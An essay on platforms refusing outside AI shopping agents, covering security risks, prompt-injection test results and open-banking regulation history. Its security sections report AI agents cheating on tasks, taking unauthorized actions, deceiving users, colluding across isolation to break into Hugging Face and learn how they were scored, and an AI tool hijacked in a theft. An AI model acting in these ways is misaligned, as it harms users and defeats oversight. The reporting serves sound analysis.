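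A shop may also block outside agents without meaning to favor its own. Cloudflare offers any website a free tool, Turnstile, that screens out automated visitors. A small retailer that installs it to stop fraud could accidentally turn away a customer's shopping agent. Counting failed purchases would therefore exaggerate how often platforms reserve access for their own agents.

Terms of service are also poor evidence of how a platform treats outside agents. Many sites have banned bots for years but rarely enforce the ban against individual customers. A shop's announcement that it welcomes agents can be just as misleading if it invites few of them or the connection often fails. A useful test would give the same task to a person, the platform's own agent and several outside agents, using similar accounts, and repeat it over several months. If the outside agents kept failing at a step where the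 platform's agent succeeded, the platform would need to explain the difference.

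## Security as a reason to refuse access

When a platform's own agent succeeds where outside agents fail, the platform will usually cite security. The word covers several different risks. A thief can steal a customer's login from the company that makes the agent. A criminal can pose as a customer's agent. Text on a web page can mislead a legitimate agent, and an agent can exceed its instructions even when no one attacks it. A measure that stops one of these may do nothing about another.

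### Stolen logins and false agents

A company that stores logins for millions of people is an obvious target for thieves. If a thief steals a customer's retailer login from it and orders a $400 printer on the saved card, the card issuer will usually refund the customer and recover the money from the retailer, which has already shipped the printer and so bears the loss. Access tokens reduce this risk a great deal, because a stolen token opens less of the account and the retailer can cancel it. Password theft is therefore a good reason to refuse agents that collect passwords, but not those that would use tokens if the retailer offered them.

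Tokens offer less protection against impostors. Suppose a criminal buys a list of stolen passwords and writes a program that poses as a well-known shopping agent and signs in to each account. The retailer again tends to bear the loss. Limiting the agent's permissions doesn't help much, because the criminal can sign in with the customer's password and approve whatever the program requests. The retailer needs evidence that the agent is genuine and that the real customer sent it.

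FDX warns that a bank unable to tell customers' assistants from unauthorized scrapers may block both. Companies now sell "Know Your Agent" checks, but FDX finds that these mostly verify the agent and do less to verify the customer behind it. A genuine agent that a thief has connected to someone else's account could pass such a check.

### Misleading an honest agent

Prompt injection is a particular problem for shopping agents because much of what they read, including product descriptions and reviews, comes from strangers. The customer is usually the first to suffer, by paying for the wrong product or having private information leaked. If the customer disputes the charge, the retailer may lose the money instead. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 to open large platforms to users' agents, does not settle who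 pays in such cases.

A $40 spending limit caps what a misled agent can waste on one order, but it doesn't protect information. An agent with read-only access to ten years of order history can't buy anything, but a malicious web page might still get it to send that history to someone else.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, has measured how often such attacks work. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for a model Anthropic released in late 2025. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts, and 63% with 100. Competing models did worse, with rates as high as 92%. The number of attempts matters because an attacker can plant text on many pages and wait for many agents to read it.

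The setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attempts against the next model, Opus 4.6, failed in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. An agent that clicks through a retailer's pages is more like the model operating a graphical interface.

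By July the figures were much lower. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers failed against Anthropic's Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Anthropic tested Opus 5 separately on programming, computer use and browser use, against attackers that adapt to the model's responses. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to injected instructions in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The companies used different tests, so these results don't show which model is safer.

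The software around the model also affects security. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. So a retailer that knows which model an agent uses still doesn't know how well the agent's maker has protected it.

Even a test in which no attack succeeds needs careful interpretation. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test its programming agent, Claude Code, in a mode that replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack worked. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample.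 That rate doesn't carry over to cartridge orders, because shopping agents, unlike programming agents, usually can't run software. But the 720 failed attacks, like the 129 browser scenarios, only measured resistance to methods the testers had thought of. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

These tests also don't measure how often a consumer's agent encounters hostile text. Suppose 2.5 million people use an agent every day, one in 10,000 of their agents reads a hostile page, and 2% of those attacks work. There would be five victims a day. If one agent in 100 read such a page, there would be 500. A retailer could learn a lot about how common hostile text is by searching its own listings and reviews for planted instructions, and a count from that search would be better evidence for a ban than any attack success rate measured in a laboratory.

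### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent can do the wrong thing without being attacked. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The user will often have to pay, though the hotel may face a dispute over a refund. A spending limit would prevent the most expensive bookings, but not an affordable one in the wrong part of the city.

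In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compared how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest.

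One of these models cheated almost 80 times as often as another, so the tracker supports choosing among outside agents rather than banning them all. It is much weaker evidence about shopping. An agent that claims to have compared five cartridges after looking at one has cheated its user, but the retailer has lost nothing. Faisal describes a case closer to what platforms fear, in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

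Agents from a maker with low scores can still go out of bounds. Stokel-Walker reported in August 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that agents from the two companies with the best results took unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. The Institute didn't prompt any model to cheat, and it treats its results as minimum estimates because its detection software may miss some cheating.

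METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from a research organization that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. At least 18 of the listed incidents came from METR's own evaluations, so the list is a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter such behavior. Still, it suggests that a platform would benefit greatly from seeing an agent's logs. Requiring the user's approval, as Scalable Capital does for trades, also helps, whichever model the agent uses.

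In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. This was the most alarming case of the year, though it had little to do with consumers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had communicated, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The attackers' main aim seems to have been to learn how a program was scoring their test.

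No customer had sent these agents and no account holder had given them access, so a rule on delegated access would have made no difference. The break-in shows that a leading AI company can lose control of its agents, so a retailer may reasonably ask how an agent's maker monitors its agents and how quickly it can stop them. But the incident doesn't show how often an agent acting for a customer will misbehave, so it is weak grounds for refusing one that is ordering a cartridge.

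### What the banks did in 2015

American banks made a similar argument about aggregators long before AI agents existed. In November 2015, the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America had slowed or cut off the flow of data to aggregators and budgeting sites such as Mint. Customers saw old balances in their apps. The banks cited the security of customers' information and the load on their servers.

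Both concerns were reasonable, given how many passwords aggregators held and how often their software logged in. In his letter to shareholders the following April, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, complained that outside companies took far more data than they needed and often kept collecting it for years. He also warned that if an aggregator's employee used a customer's password to steal money, the customer might bear the loss.

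The banks did not apply their security objections consistently to their own products. Bank of America's My Portfolio service, for example, used the aggregator Yodlee to bring together customers' accounts at other companies. In October 2016, Richard Cordray, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said he was "gravely concerned" by reports that some banks were looking for ways to limit or shut off access instead of making it safe.

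There is little evidence of actual losses. No large theft of bank passwords from a major American aggregator seems to have become public. This is only mildly reassuring, because when a thief logs in with the right password, the bank has little sign of where the thief got it. In September 2019, Kenneth Blanco, director of the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, said that criminals in some cases appeared to be using aggregators to take over accounts and send fraudulent wires. CNBC reported in July 2025 that an internal JPMorgan memo linked payments involving aggregators to about $50 million in fraud claims. Fraud claims are not proven losses, and JPMorgan was pressing aggregators to pay for data at the time.

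In most of the fraud that Blanco described, impostors used stolen information to open accounts with financial apps and then exploited the apps' links to banks. Replacing passwords with tokens wouldn't necessarily stop this, since the person approving the connection may be the thief. The huge password leak that the banks feared in 2015 hasn't visibly happened, but a less dramatic kind of fraud developed alongside the safer connections.

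The banks eventually gave the companies they had blocked another way to get data. In January 2017 JPMorgan agreed to supply data to Intuit, which owned Mint, without Intuit needing customers' passwords, and it made its agreement with Plaid in 2018. This suggests that the security concern was at least partly real. But Intuit waited 14 months and Plaid almost three years, and JPMorgan wrote many of the conditions, so the cut-offs also seem to have suited the banks.

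### Telling a reason from a pretext

A platform can have a real security concern and a commercial motive at once, so looking for its true motive may not get very far. It is more useful to ask whether the security concern would justify the refusal by itself. Four questions help:

- Does the rule also bind the platform's own agent?
- Would a less restrictive measure deal with the danger?
- Is there evidence of the danger, from incidents or from tests of this agent?
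- Can the refused agent fix the fault and come back?

The last question is probably the most revealing, because to answer it the platform has to specify what would be good enough. A retailer that wants agents to identify themselves can publish a method and admit those that use it, but one that mainly wants to avoid competition will struggle to name a condition it would be happy for an outside agent to meet.

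Amazon's complaint that Muse did not identify itself is serious, and it is a fair reason to keep Muse out until it does. Meta could fix the problem by having Muse sign its requests. If Meta offers this and Amazon still refuses access, Amazon will need another reason. Amazon weakened its case by initially asking Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse altogether, a request that no change to the agent's behavior could satisfy.

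Amazon also objected that Muse seemed to capture customers' credentials, and outsiders can't easily check Meta's assurance that the agent never sees them. Tokens, which let software connect to an account without the password, would largely remove the disagreement, but only Amazon can issue them for Amazon accounts. It already does this for sellers who connect outside software to their seller accounts. If a platform refuses agents because they use passwords but offers no alternative, the agents' developers can't resolve the objection.

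The evidence on prompt injection is stronger for Perplexity's Comet than for Muse. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that text on a web page could mislead Comet's assistant into exposing private information. Perplexity released fixes. Brave's finding was a good reason to worry about Comet at the time, but it is not evidence about an agent that another company released a year later. Amazon's description of Comet as "uniquely reckless", quoted by Law360, is hard to defend, since the published tests found the same weakness in models from several companies.

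Amazon's own agent, Alexa for Shopping, draws on product pages and reviews written by strangers, so planted text could mislead it too. But an outside agent faces more of this text because it may also read the user's email and visit other sites. Amazon could require outside agents to pass the same tests as Alexa and, as Walmart does, have customers confirm each purchase by default. Amazon may have unpublished evidence against Muse, but its stated reasons are a much better case for conditions on access than for an indefinite ban.

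Outsiders could judge security refusals more easily if platforms had to report them. Under Warner's bill, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, a platform could set security conditions and revoke the access of malicious agents, but it would have to report denials to the Federal Trade Commission, and the denials would be subject to administrative review. The firm adds that the bill does not settle how far mandatory access would give attackers new ways into a platform.

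### The agent that a platform can repair

Amazon can fairly answer the comparison with Alexa by pointing out that it can diagnose and fix Alexa's errors but not Muse's. If Alexa orders the wrong cartridge, Amazon's engineers can read its logs and correct the cause, perhaps the same day. Meta could replace the model behind Muse overnight, and Amazon would see only a change in what the agent clicked.

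Gray Swan's results strengthen this answer, because two Google models had very different cheating rates. A platform that trusts an agent because of the company behind it could be badly wrong after a single change of model, such as a switch to a cheaper one.

Microsoft's experience also shows the value of being able to fix flaws. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for office work, that could have let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything. Cross cites it as an example of prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Yet Copilot was Microsoft's own agent on its own platform, and it was outside researchers who found the flaw.

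In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's November report on the exchange's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element in the theft was the victim's AI, not the attacker's (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026).

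Binance could have inspected and repaired that tool at any time, but the theft still happened. Companies also tend to give their own software more access than outside software. An outside agent with permission to spend $40 from one customer's account can lose that $40 if it is misled, while a hijacked internal tool may help an attacker reach every customer's money.

One theft can't show that platforms' own agents are generally more dangerous than outside ones. Segal argued that the other steps in the attack needed no AI, and the tool was not a shopping assistant for customers. Outside agents can concentrate risk too, since a company that holds tokens for ten million accounts is a tempting target even if each token gives only limited access. Still, the theft makes it hard to treat a platform's ownership of an agent as proof that the agent is safe. A platform that wants to rely on its ability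 to inspect and repair its agent should have to show that it actually inspects and repairs it.

Platforms can also get part of this ability by agreement. A retailer could require an agent's maker to share logs of disputed orders, give notice before changing the model and keep someone on call who can switch the agent off. The retailer would still have to wait for the maker to fix the agent, but it could suspend the agent's tokens in the meantime.

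## What happened when banks were made to open their interfaces

American banks mostly decided for themselves when to replace passwords with tokens and what conditions to attach. Governments in the EU, the UK and Australia instead ordered banks to give outside companies access, with very different results. UK customers now make about 40 million payments a month through the interfaces the law required. Australia's system had attracted fewer than one bank customer in 300 three and a half years after it began.

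### The EU's payment services directive

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) took effect in January 2018. It gave customers a right to use two kinds of outside service with any payment account they could access online. Account information services read account data, as a budgeting app does. Payment initiation services start a transfer from the customer's bank account, for example at a shop's checkout, so the customer doesn't need a card.

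A company needs approval from a national financial regulator to offer either service. Banks must then give it access without a contract, which in practice means without a fee. JPMorgan could set conditions for Plaid in 2018 because Plaid needed its agreement, but a European bank could not do the same to an approved company.

PSD2 also introduced strong customer authentication, which requires customers to prove who they are with two different kinds of evidence, such as a password and a code sent to their phone, or a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval must also be specific to the amount and the recipient. If a customer approves €34 for a retailer, a thief can't reuse that approval to send €400 to someone else. The signed purchase mandates that Google and others have designed for AI agents work on much the same principle.

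From September 2019, banks had to give outside companies either a dedicated interface (an API built for them) or access through the bank's ordinary website, where the companies had to identify themselves. A bank that chose an API normally also had to let them use the website as a fallback when the API failed. Regulators could exempt a bank from providing the fallback if its API worked well enough. The exemption was meant to reward banks for building good APIs.

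The fallback put little pressure on banks to keep their APIs working. Most outside companies in Europe connect through APIs and don't have the technology to scrape a website, according to The Paypers, a payments publication. AI agents could switch to a retailer's website within seconds if its API went down, so a fallback rule would give the retailer a much stronger reason to keep the API working. But the API's spending limits wouldn't apply while agents used the website.

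### How banks obstructed the companies they had to admit

Suppose a German customer wants to pay a shop through an outside payment app. In the bank's own app, a fingerprint would be enough. The outside app has to send the customer to the bank's website, which doesn't accept fingerprints. There the customer types in a 22-character account number, logs in with a password and a code, confirms that the app has permission, and then authenticates again to approve the payment. The bank has provided the interface the law requires, but many customers will give up before paying.

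Each of those extra steps resembles a prohibited obstacle listed in the Payment Services Regulation, the EU's planned replacement for these rules. The final compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) would also bar banks from shortening account holders' names and require them to make the API as reliable as their own website. Lawmakers would hardly have needed such detailed rules if banks had already been doing all this.

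Some of the trouble came from the rules. PSD2's technical standards prohibited "obstacles" without defining them clearly, and banks that had to refund fraud victims had a legitimate reason to add checks. Europe also had several API standards, and banks interpreted even the same standard differently, so an app that worked with one bank might need weeks of changes to work with another.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's national bank regulators, tried to settle the matter with an opinion in June 2020. Under the opinion, as summarized in Tink's *PSD2 APIs*, logging in through an outside app should be as smooth as in the bank's own app, and customers shouldn't have to type in their account numbers. Tink connects apps to banks and had asked for the clarification, so it had an interest in a strict reading.

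Banks were slow to change, and in February 2021 the EBA issued a second opinion. According to Tink's *What the EBA putting its foot down on PSD2 API obstacles*, the EBA asked national regulators to make banks remove the obstacles within a reasonable time and to revoke the fallback exemptions of those that didn't. The EBA left enforcement to the national regulators, and some pursued it less vigorously than others. Vixio's *Is The EU On Track To Solve Its Open Banking Problem?* reports the complaint that weak enforcement after PSD2 had held open banking back.

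ETPPA, a trade association of outside companies, wrote in The Paypers' *PSD2 lessons and future outlook* that several years of work had still not produced a coherent system in which its members could succeed. In The Paypers' *Addressing burning industry questions*, the Nordic bank Nordea responded to a common criticism. The bank agreed that an API should perform at least as well as online banking but argued that the two are hard to compare because people and outside companies use them so differently.

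Nordea has a point about measurement, but that doesn't explain why customers had to log in a second time or type in their account number. Much of the evidence of obstruction comes from companies that wanted easier access. But EU lawmakers also heard from the banks, and in 2026, six years after the EBA's first opinion, they concluded that "many unjustified obstacles" remained.

A retailer that had to admit AI agents could obstruct them in similar ways. It could make the customer sign in again for every order, or leave past purchases out of the API so the agent can't tell which cartridge fits the customer's printer. If the law required only that the retailer offer an API, the retailer could do both and still comply.

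### The UK's order to nine banks

The UK applied PSD2 too, but its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), had already gone further. In 2016 it found that the large banks did not have to compete hard for customers, and that only about 3% of customers switched their personal account in a year. Its 2017 order required nine banks to adopt a common API standard and to pay for a new organization to write it. An app built for one of the nine could therefore connect to the other eight with relatively little extra work.

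Besides the data format, that organization, now succeeded by Open Banking Limited, produced tools that test whether a bank's API follows the standard, and guidelines and a checklist for what the customer sees. Open Banking Limited's *Dedicated Interface Requirements* (2024) describes them. A bank that follows the data format but adds a pointless screen would fail the checklist. Open Banking Limited also publishes how often each bank's API is available and how fast it responds, so a bank with a poor API can't easily blame the apps.

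Five of the nine banks missed the January 2018 deadline, and the CMA did not declare the whole program complete until September 2024. The head of the new organization resigned in 2021 after an independent review criticized how it was run. But the CMA had only nine banks to oversee and the power to give each of them binding instructions, whereas European regulators were dealing with thousands of banks in more than two dozen countries.

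Use has grown steadily. FF News reported that UK customers made 3.86 million open banking payments in January 2022, helped by a new option to pay tax bills this way. In June 2026 they made 40.16 million, according to *UK Open Banking passes billion payments & 100bn API calls* (Lagonsin, 2026). The nine banks' APIs answered 2.81 billion requests that month, about 70 for every payment, so most of the traffic probably came from apps reading accounts. The average response took 349 milliseconds, and availability was 99.80%, equivalent to about an hour and a half of downtime in the month.

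The number of users is less certain. Payment Expert's *UK Open banking hits 16 million users with VRPs around the corner* (2025) reports more than 16 million in December 2025. Open Banking Limited had described a slightly lower figure, from July, as equivalent to nearly one in three adults. But according to The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026*, these figures count connections, so a person with accounts at several banks can be counted more than once. The total also includes businesses. The 351 million open banking payments reported in Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking in 2025* were still less than 1% of all UK payments that year.

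Variable recurring payments are the fastest-growing type of payment and the most relevant to AI agents. The customer approves limits once, such as a maximum per payment, a maximum per month and an end date. An app can then start payments within those limits without asking again, and the bank rejects any that exceed them. The nine banks must offer this free for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts, for example to avoid an overdraft. Sweeping payments nearly doubled in 2025.

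A retailer could use the same design for the printer cartridge. The customer would allow up to $40 an order and $80 a month until December, and the retailer would enforce both limits. The agent could then buy cartridges without asking the customer each time, and if it ordered repeatedly by mistake, the customer would lose at most $80 a month. British banks already run a system like this at scale for sweeping, which is unusually safe because it moves money between the customer's own accounts. Variable recurring payments to other companies were still about to launch commercially at the end of 2025.

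### Australia's costly system

Australia passed its Consumer Data Right in 2019 and applied it to the four largest banks from July 2020. Parliament meant it to cover the whole economy, and it was extended to energy companies in 2022. On paper it had much of what the EU's system lacked. A government body wrote one set of data standards, and the competition regulator could penalize companies that broke the rules. In 2025, National Australia Bank paid A$751,200 in penalties over allegations that it had failed to share accurate information about credit limits.

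Few Australian bank customers used the data-sharing system. A 2024 review by the consulting firm Accenture found that 0.31% of them had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023, and that banks had spent about A$1.5 billion on the system. The Australian Banking Association commissioned the review and wanted lighter obligations, so the cost estimate deserves some caution. But the government also accepted that the system had cost more and achieved less than hoped, and in August 2024 it announced changes to simplify the system.

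There are several plausible reasons. The Australian system let outside companies read data but not start payments, and payments have driven much of the recent growth in the UK. Companies had to go through demanding accreditation, and customers faced long consent screens. Screen scraping also remained legal, so a budgeting app could keep asking customers for their passwords instead of paying to join the official system. The effects of these factors are hard to separate because they all applied at once.

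Australia's experience shows that a mandate shouldn't be judged by how complete its rules are. If a government required retailers to build an API that only let agents look up old orders, retailers would pay for an interface that hardly anyone used, and agents would keep using customers' passwords to buy things. A sensible mandate would start with the few tasks people most want agents to do, which in retail means placing orders.

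### Studies of open banking's effects

Usage figures don't measure whether customers are better off. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Bahaj, Buchak and colleagues (2024) found that 49 countries had adopted open banking policies. They compared venture capital investment in financial technology companies before and after each country acted, relative to other countries, and found that it rose by about half.

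That is a large effect, but investment is an early sign of competition, not a benefit to customers in itself. The comparison also can't completely rule out that governments adopt these policies when their financial technology companies are already about to grow. The study's UK data, which are closer to what customers experience, indicate that consumers used open banking to get financial advice and credit, and that small businesses formed new borrowing relationships with financial technology lenders.

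Babina and colleagues also used a mathematical model to estimate who gains and who loses. In the model, everyone gains when customers share data to get advice, because more companies enter the market and their products improve. But some customers lose when customers share data to get credit. If most borrowers with steady incomes share their bank records to get a cheaper loan, lenders will suspect that anyone who refuses has something to hide and charge them more. Borrowers who refuse only because they value privacy therefore pay more, as do those whose records show that they are expensive to serve.

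*Open Banking: Credit Market Competition When Borrowers Own the Data* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023) presents a model in which sharing bank data can, under some conditions, leave all borrowers worse off, even though sharing is voluntary. If a new lender already analyzes data better than the bank does, getting the bank's data may give it such a large advantage that the bank stops competing seriously. The new lender can then charge higher interest. This result is theoretical, and the few studies of actual borrowers are more encouraging. *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing* (Nam, 2022), for instance, found that applicants to a German online lender who shared their bank data were more likely to get a loan and paid lower interest.

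A newer study covers India, where a public payment network lets any approved app start a payment from almost any bank account. *Open Banking and Digital Payments* (Alok, Ghosh, Kulkarni and Puri, 2024) compared areas whose banks joined the network early with areas whose banks joined late. A 10% increase in payments on the network was associated with a 7% increase in credit, including credit to people who had never borrowed before. Opening the banks let new companies in but did not keep the market for apps competitive, since two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle more than 80% of the network's payments.

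Something similar could happen with AI agents. Open interfaces at every large retailer would help small agent makers, but they would also help Meta and OpenAI, which already have millions of users. The privacy result may also apply to agents. If most shoppers let their agents reveal what they have bought and how much they usually spend, a seller might offer worse terms to shoppers whose agents reveal nothing. A rule that limits agents to the data a task requires would reduce that risk.

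### The EU's second attempt

In its review, the European Commission blamed both the quality of the interfaces and weak enforcement. Its *Annexes to COM(2023)365* (2023) states that the EU needed a substantial improvement in performance and "a robust enforcement regime" before it could drop the permanent fallback. The Commission proposed the Payment Services Regulation in 2023 to achieve this.

The law is not yet in force. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on December 1, and the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of it applies 21 months after it enters into force, so banks will probably have until late 2028 to comply, about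 nine years after the EU first told them not to create obstacles.

The regulation keeps free access without a contract, despite objections from the European Banking Federation, which represents the banks. EBF (2024) argued that PSD2 had created imbalances and that banks should receive compensation. It welcomed the move to API-only access, which the banks largely got. Outside companies must use the API except in unusual circumstances, and banks no longer have to keep a permanent fallback.

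In return, the law sets much more specific requirements for the API. The API must respond at least as fast as the bank's own online banking and provide the same account information. If five requests in a row get an error or no answer within 30 seconds, the law presumes that the API is down. Each bank must publish quarterly figures on the API's availability and the share of requests that succeed, next to figures for its own website. The law also lists twelve prohibited obstacles, and regulators must have any of them removed immediately.

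Banks may also deny a licensed company access only for documented reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access, and they must tell the customer why and report the case to the regulator. Suspicion of fraud can't justify a general restriction, and a bank must apply the same fraud checks to its own payment services. Under the same rule for retailers, Amazon would have needed evidence about Muse in particular, and a regulator would have reviewed it.

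Banks check the customer's identity, but they are not allowed to check whether the customer gave an outside company permission. They must rely on what the licensed company tells them the customer agreed to. Lawmakers made this rule because they had seen banks use such checks to discourage customers from using outside companies. The rule is tolerable because regulators supervise the companies, but it would be reckless to apply it to unknown agents that anyone can run on a laptop.

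Customers get a permission dashboard inside their online banking. For each outside company, it lists the account, the purpose, the kinds of data, the expiry date and the dates the company looked at the account. Customers can withdraw a permission there at any time and restore it within 48 hours. After that, the company must delete the data it received, unless the customer chooses otherwise. The bank must not use discouraging language or prompt customers to withdraw.

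A retailer could offer the same page for agents, showing each agent's spending limit and recent orders. The record of visits would be particularly useful, because a customer could notice that an agent with one errand a month had opened the account every night. Deletion would be harder to enforce, since an agent may keep summaries of the data. The page would also not show any agent that used the customer's own password.

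The regulation contains another safeguard that would suit agents. Customers can set spending limits for each means of payment, and a higher limit requested through an app takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default. Lawmakers intended the delay to protect victims whom fraudsters persuade to raise their limits. It would also help if planted text misled an agent into raising its own limit, provided the customer was notified during the delay.

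The EU still hasn't chosen a single API standard. Banks may use any widely recognized one, so outside companies will have to keep adapting to differences between banks. The EU also lacks a single enforcer. According to the Council's text, missing data has prevented "any effective measurement" of how many people in the EU use open banking, while the UK publishes new figures every month.

### Rules for a platform's agent interface

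The European experience suggests that a right to connect an AI agent would achieve little without a common standard. Suppose a law gave customers that right at the largest online retailers, but each retailer designed its own API. The biggest agent makers could afford to build and repair dozens of connections, but a startup might manage only three. A common standard would therefore do as much for competition among agents as the right itself. The UK's approach of binding a few named companies seems better suited to online retail than the EU's, because it would spare small shops the cost of complying. Even the EU lets regulators exempt very small payment companies.

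Who writes the standard also matters. The Personal Agent Protocol is one candidate, but Meta, which helped create it, also sells an agent. The British banks paid for their standard but did not control the organization that wrote it, because the CMA had to approve the person in charge. A law would also have to allow for revisions, because agent protocols are still changing quickly.

Speed and uptime would be the easiest to measure but probably the least informative, since an API can respond in 349 milliseconds only to say that the customer must sign in again. The EU's new statistic, the share of requests that succeed, is better, but it may miss customers who abandon a login page before the app sends a request that counts. For a shop, the useful figure is the share of agent-initiated orders that result in a purchase, along with the step at which the others fail.

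Nordea's objection about comparing different things would be easier to answer in the case of agents, because a regulator could give the same task to the platform's own agent and an outside one. If Alexa completed 950 of 1,000 cartridge orders and Muse completed 600, mostly because Muse had to complete an extra login, Amazon would have to remove the login or justify it.

An enforcer must then be able to act on the result within weeks. National regulators in the EU could have forced banks to remove obstacles after 2020, but many outside companies were still waiting years later, and a startup can run out of money in that time. An enforcer for agents would need engineers who can reproduce a failed order, access to the platform's logs, and the power to fine the platform daily until the order goes through.

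## What access costs and who pays

EU law makes banks give licensed companies access for free, and a similar rule nearly took effect in the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Personal Financial Data Rights Final Rule* (October 2024) ordered banks to share data with the apps their customers had authorized and prohibited them from charging for it. The largest banks had until April 2026 to comply and the smaller ones had up to four years more, but no bank has had to comply so far. JPMorgan now charges for the data, and the dispute is mostly about how much banks may charge.

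### From a ban on fees to a price list

In July 2025, while the Bureau was asking a court to strike down its own rule, JPMorgan sent price sheets to the data aggregators. The fees would have come to hundreds of millions of dollars, with higher rates for companies that handle payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025). Some exceeded what a company earned on a transaction by as much as 1,000%. Steve Boms, whose trade group represents aggregators and apps that would have paid the fees, put the cost at 60% to well over 100% of the recipients' annual revenue, as quoted in East & Partners' *Fintechs Push Back on “Devastating” JPMorgan API Charge* (2025). JPMorgan was still willing to negotiate, and answered that its contracts had always allowed it to charge.

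JPMorgan complained mainly about the volume of requests. It received 1.89 billion from outside companies in June 2025, and customers started only 13% of them, according to an internal memo described in Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). The rest, about 1.64 billion, ran in the background. Payments Dive reported that Kate Prochaska, a managing director at the bank, later said some aggregators took up to 50% more customer information than the apps needed.

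Background requests can be useful. An app that warns customers about a low balance has to check the account when they aren't using the app. The Center Square gives the example of Carefull, which looks for unusual transactions that may be early signs of dementia and would be of little use if it worked only when the customer opened it. But in a survey by The Clearing House, which large banks own, 78% of app users didn't know that aggregators regularly collect data even when an app is closed or deleted, according to JPMorganChase's *Open banking should be built on trust*.

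The fees turned allies of President Trump, including Donald Trump Jr. and the cryptocurrency investor Tyler Winklevoss, against JPMorgan, according to The Washington Reporter's *CFPB preparing to allow big bank fees on digital transactions*. Cryptocurrency companies rely on links to customers' bank accounts. On July 29, less than three weeks after news of the price sheets, the Bureau told the court that it would rewrite the rule instead of having it struck down. In August it asked the public whether banks should be able to charge fees.

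In September 2025, JPMorgan agreed to charge Plaid fractions of a cent per request for customer data, according to people who spoke to American Banker. Plaid said it would not pass the fees on to its 7,000 clients. By November the bank also had deals with Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya. Together the four companies made more than 95% of the requests from apps, according to Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025). JPMorgan accepted less than it had first asked, and the aggregators won concessions on how it would handle their requests. The bank's spokesperson said "the free market worked," but an aggregator can't offer an app's users a substitute for the bank where they keep their money.

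### Where the American rule stands

On October 29, 2025, a federal court in Kentucky suspended the rule's deadlines and barred the Bureau from enforcing it until the rewrite is finished. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reports that the court found the rule probably exceeded the Bureau's authority and was arbitrary. No court has struck the rule down, so its ban on fees formally remains, but the Bureau can't enforce it against JPMorgan.

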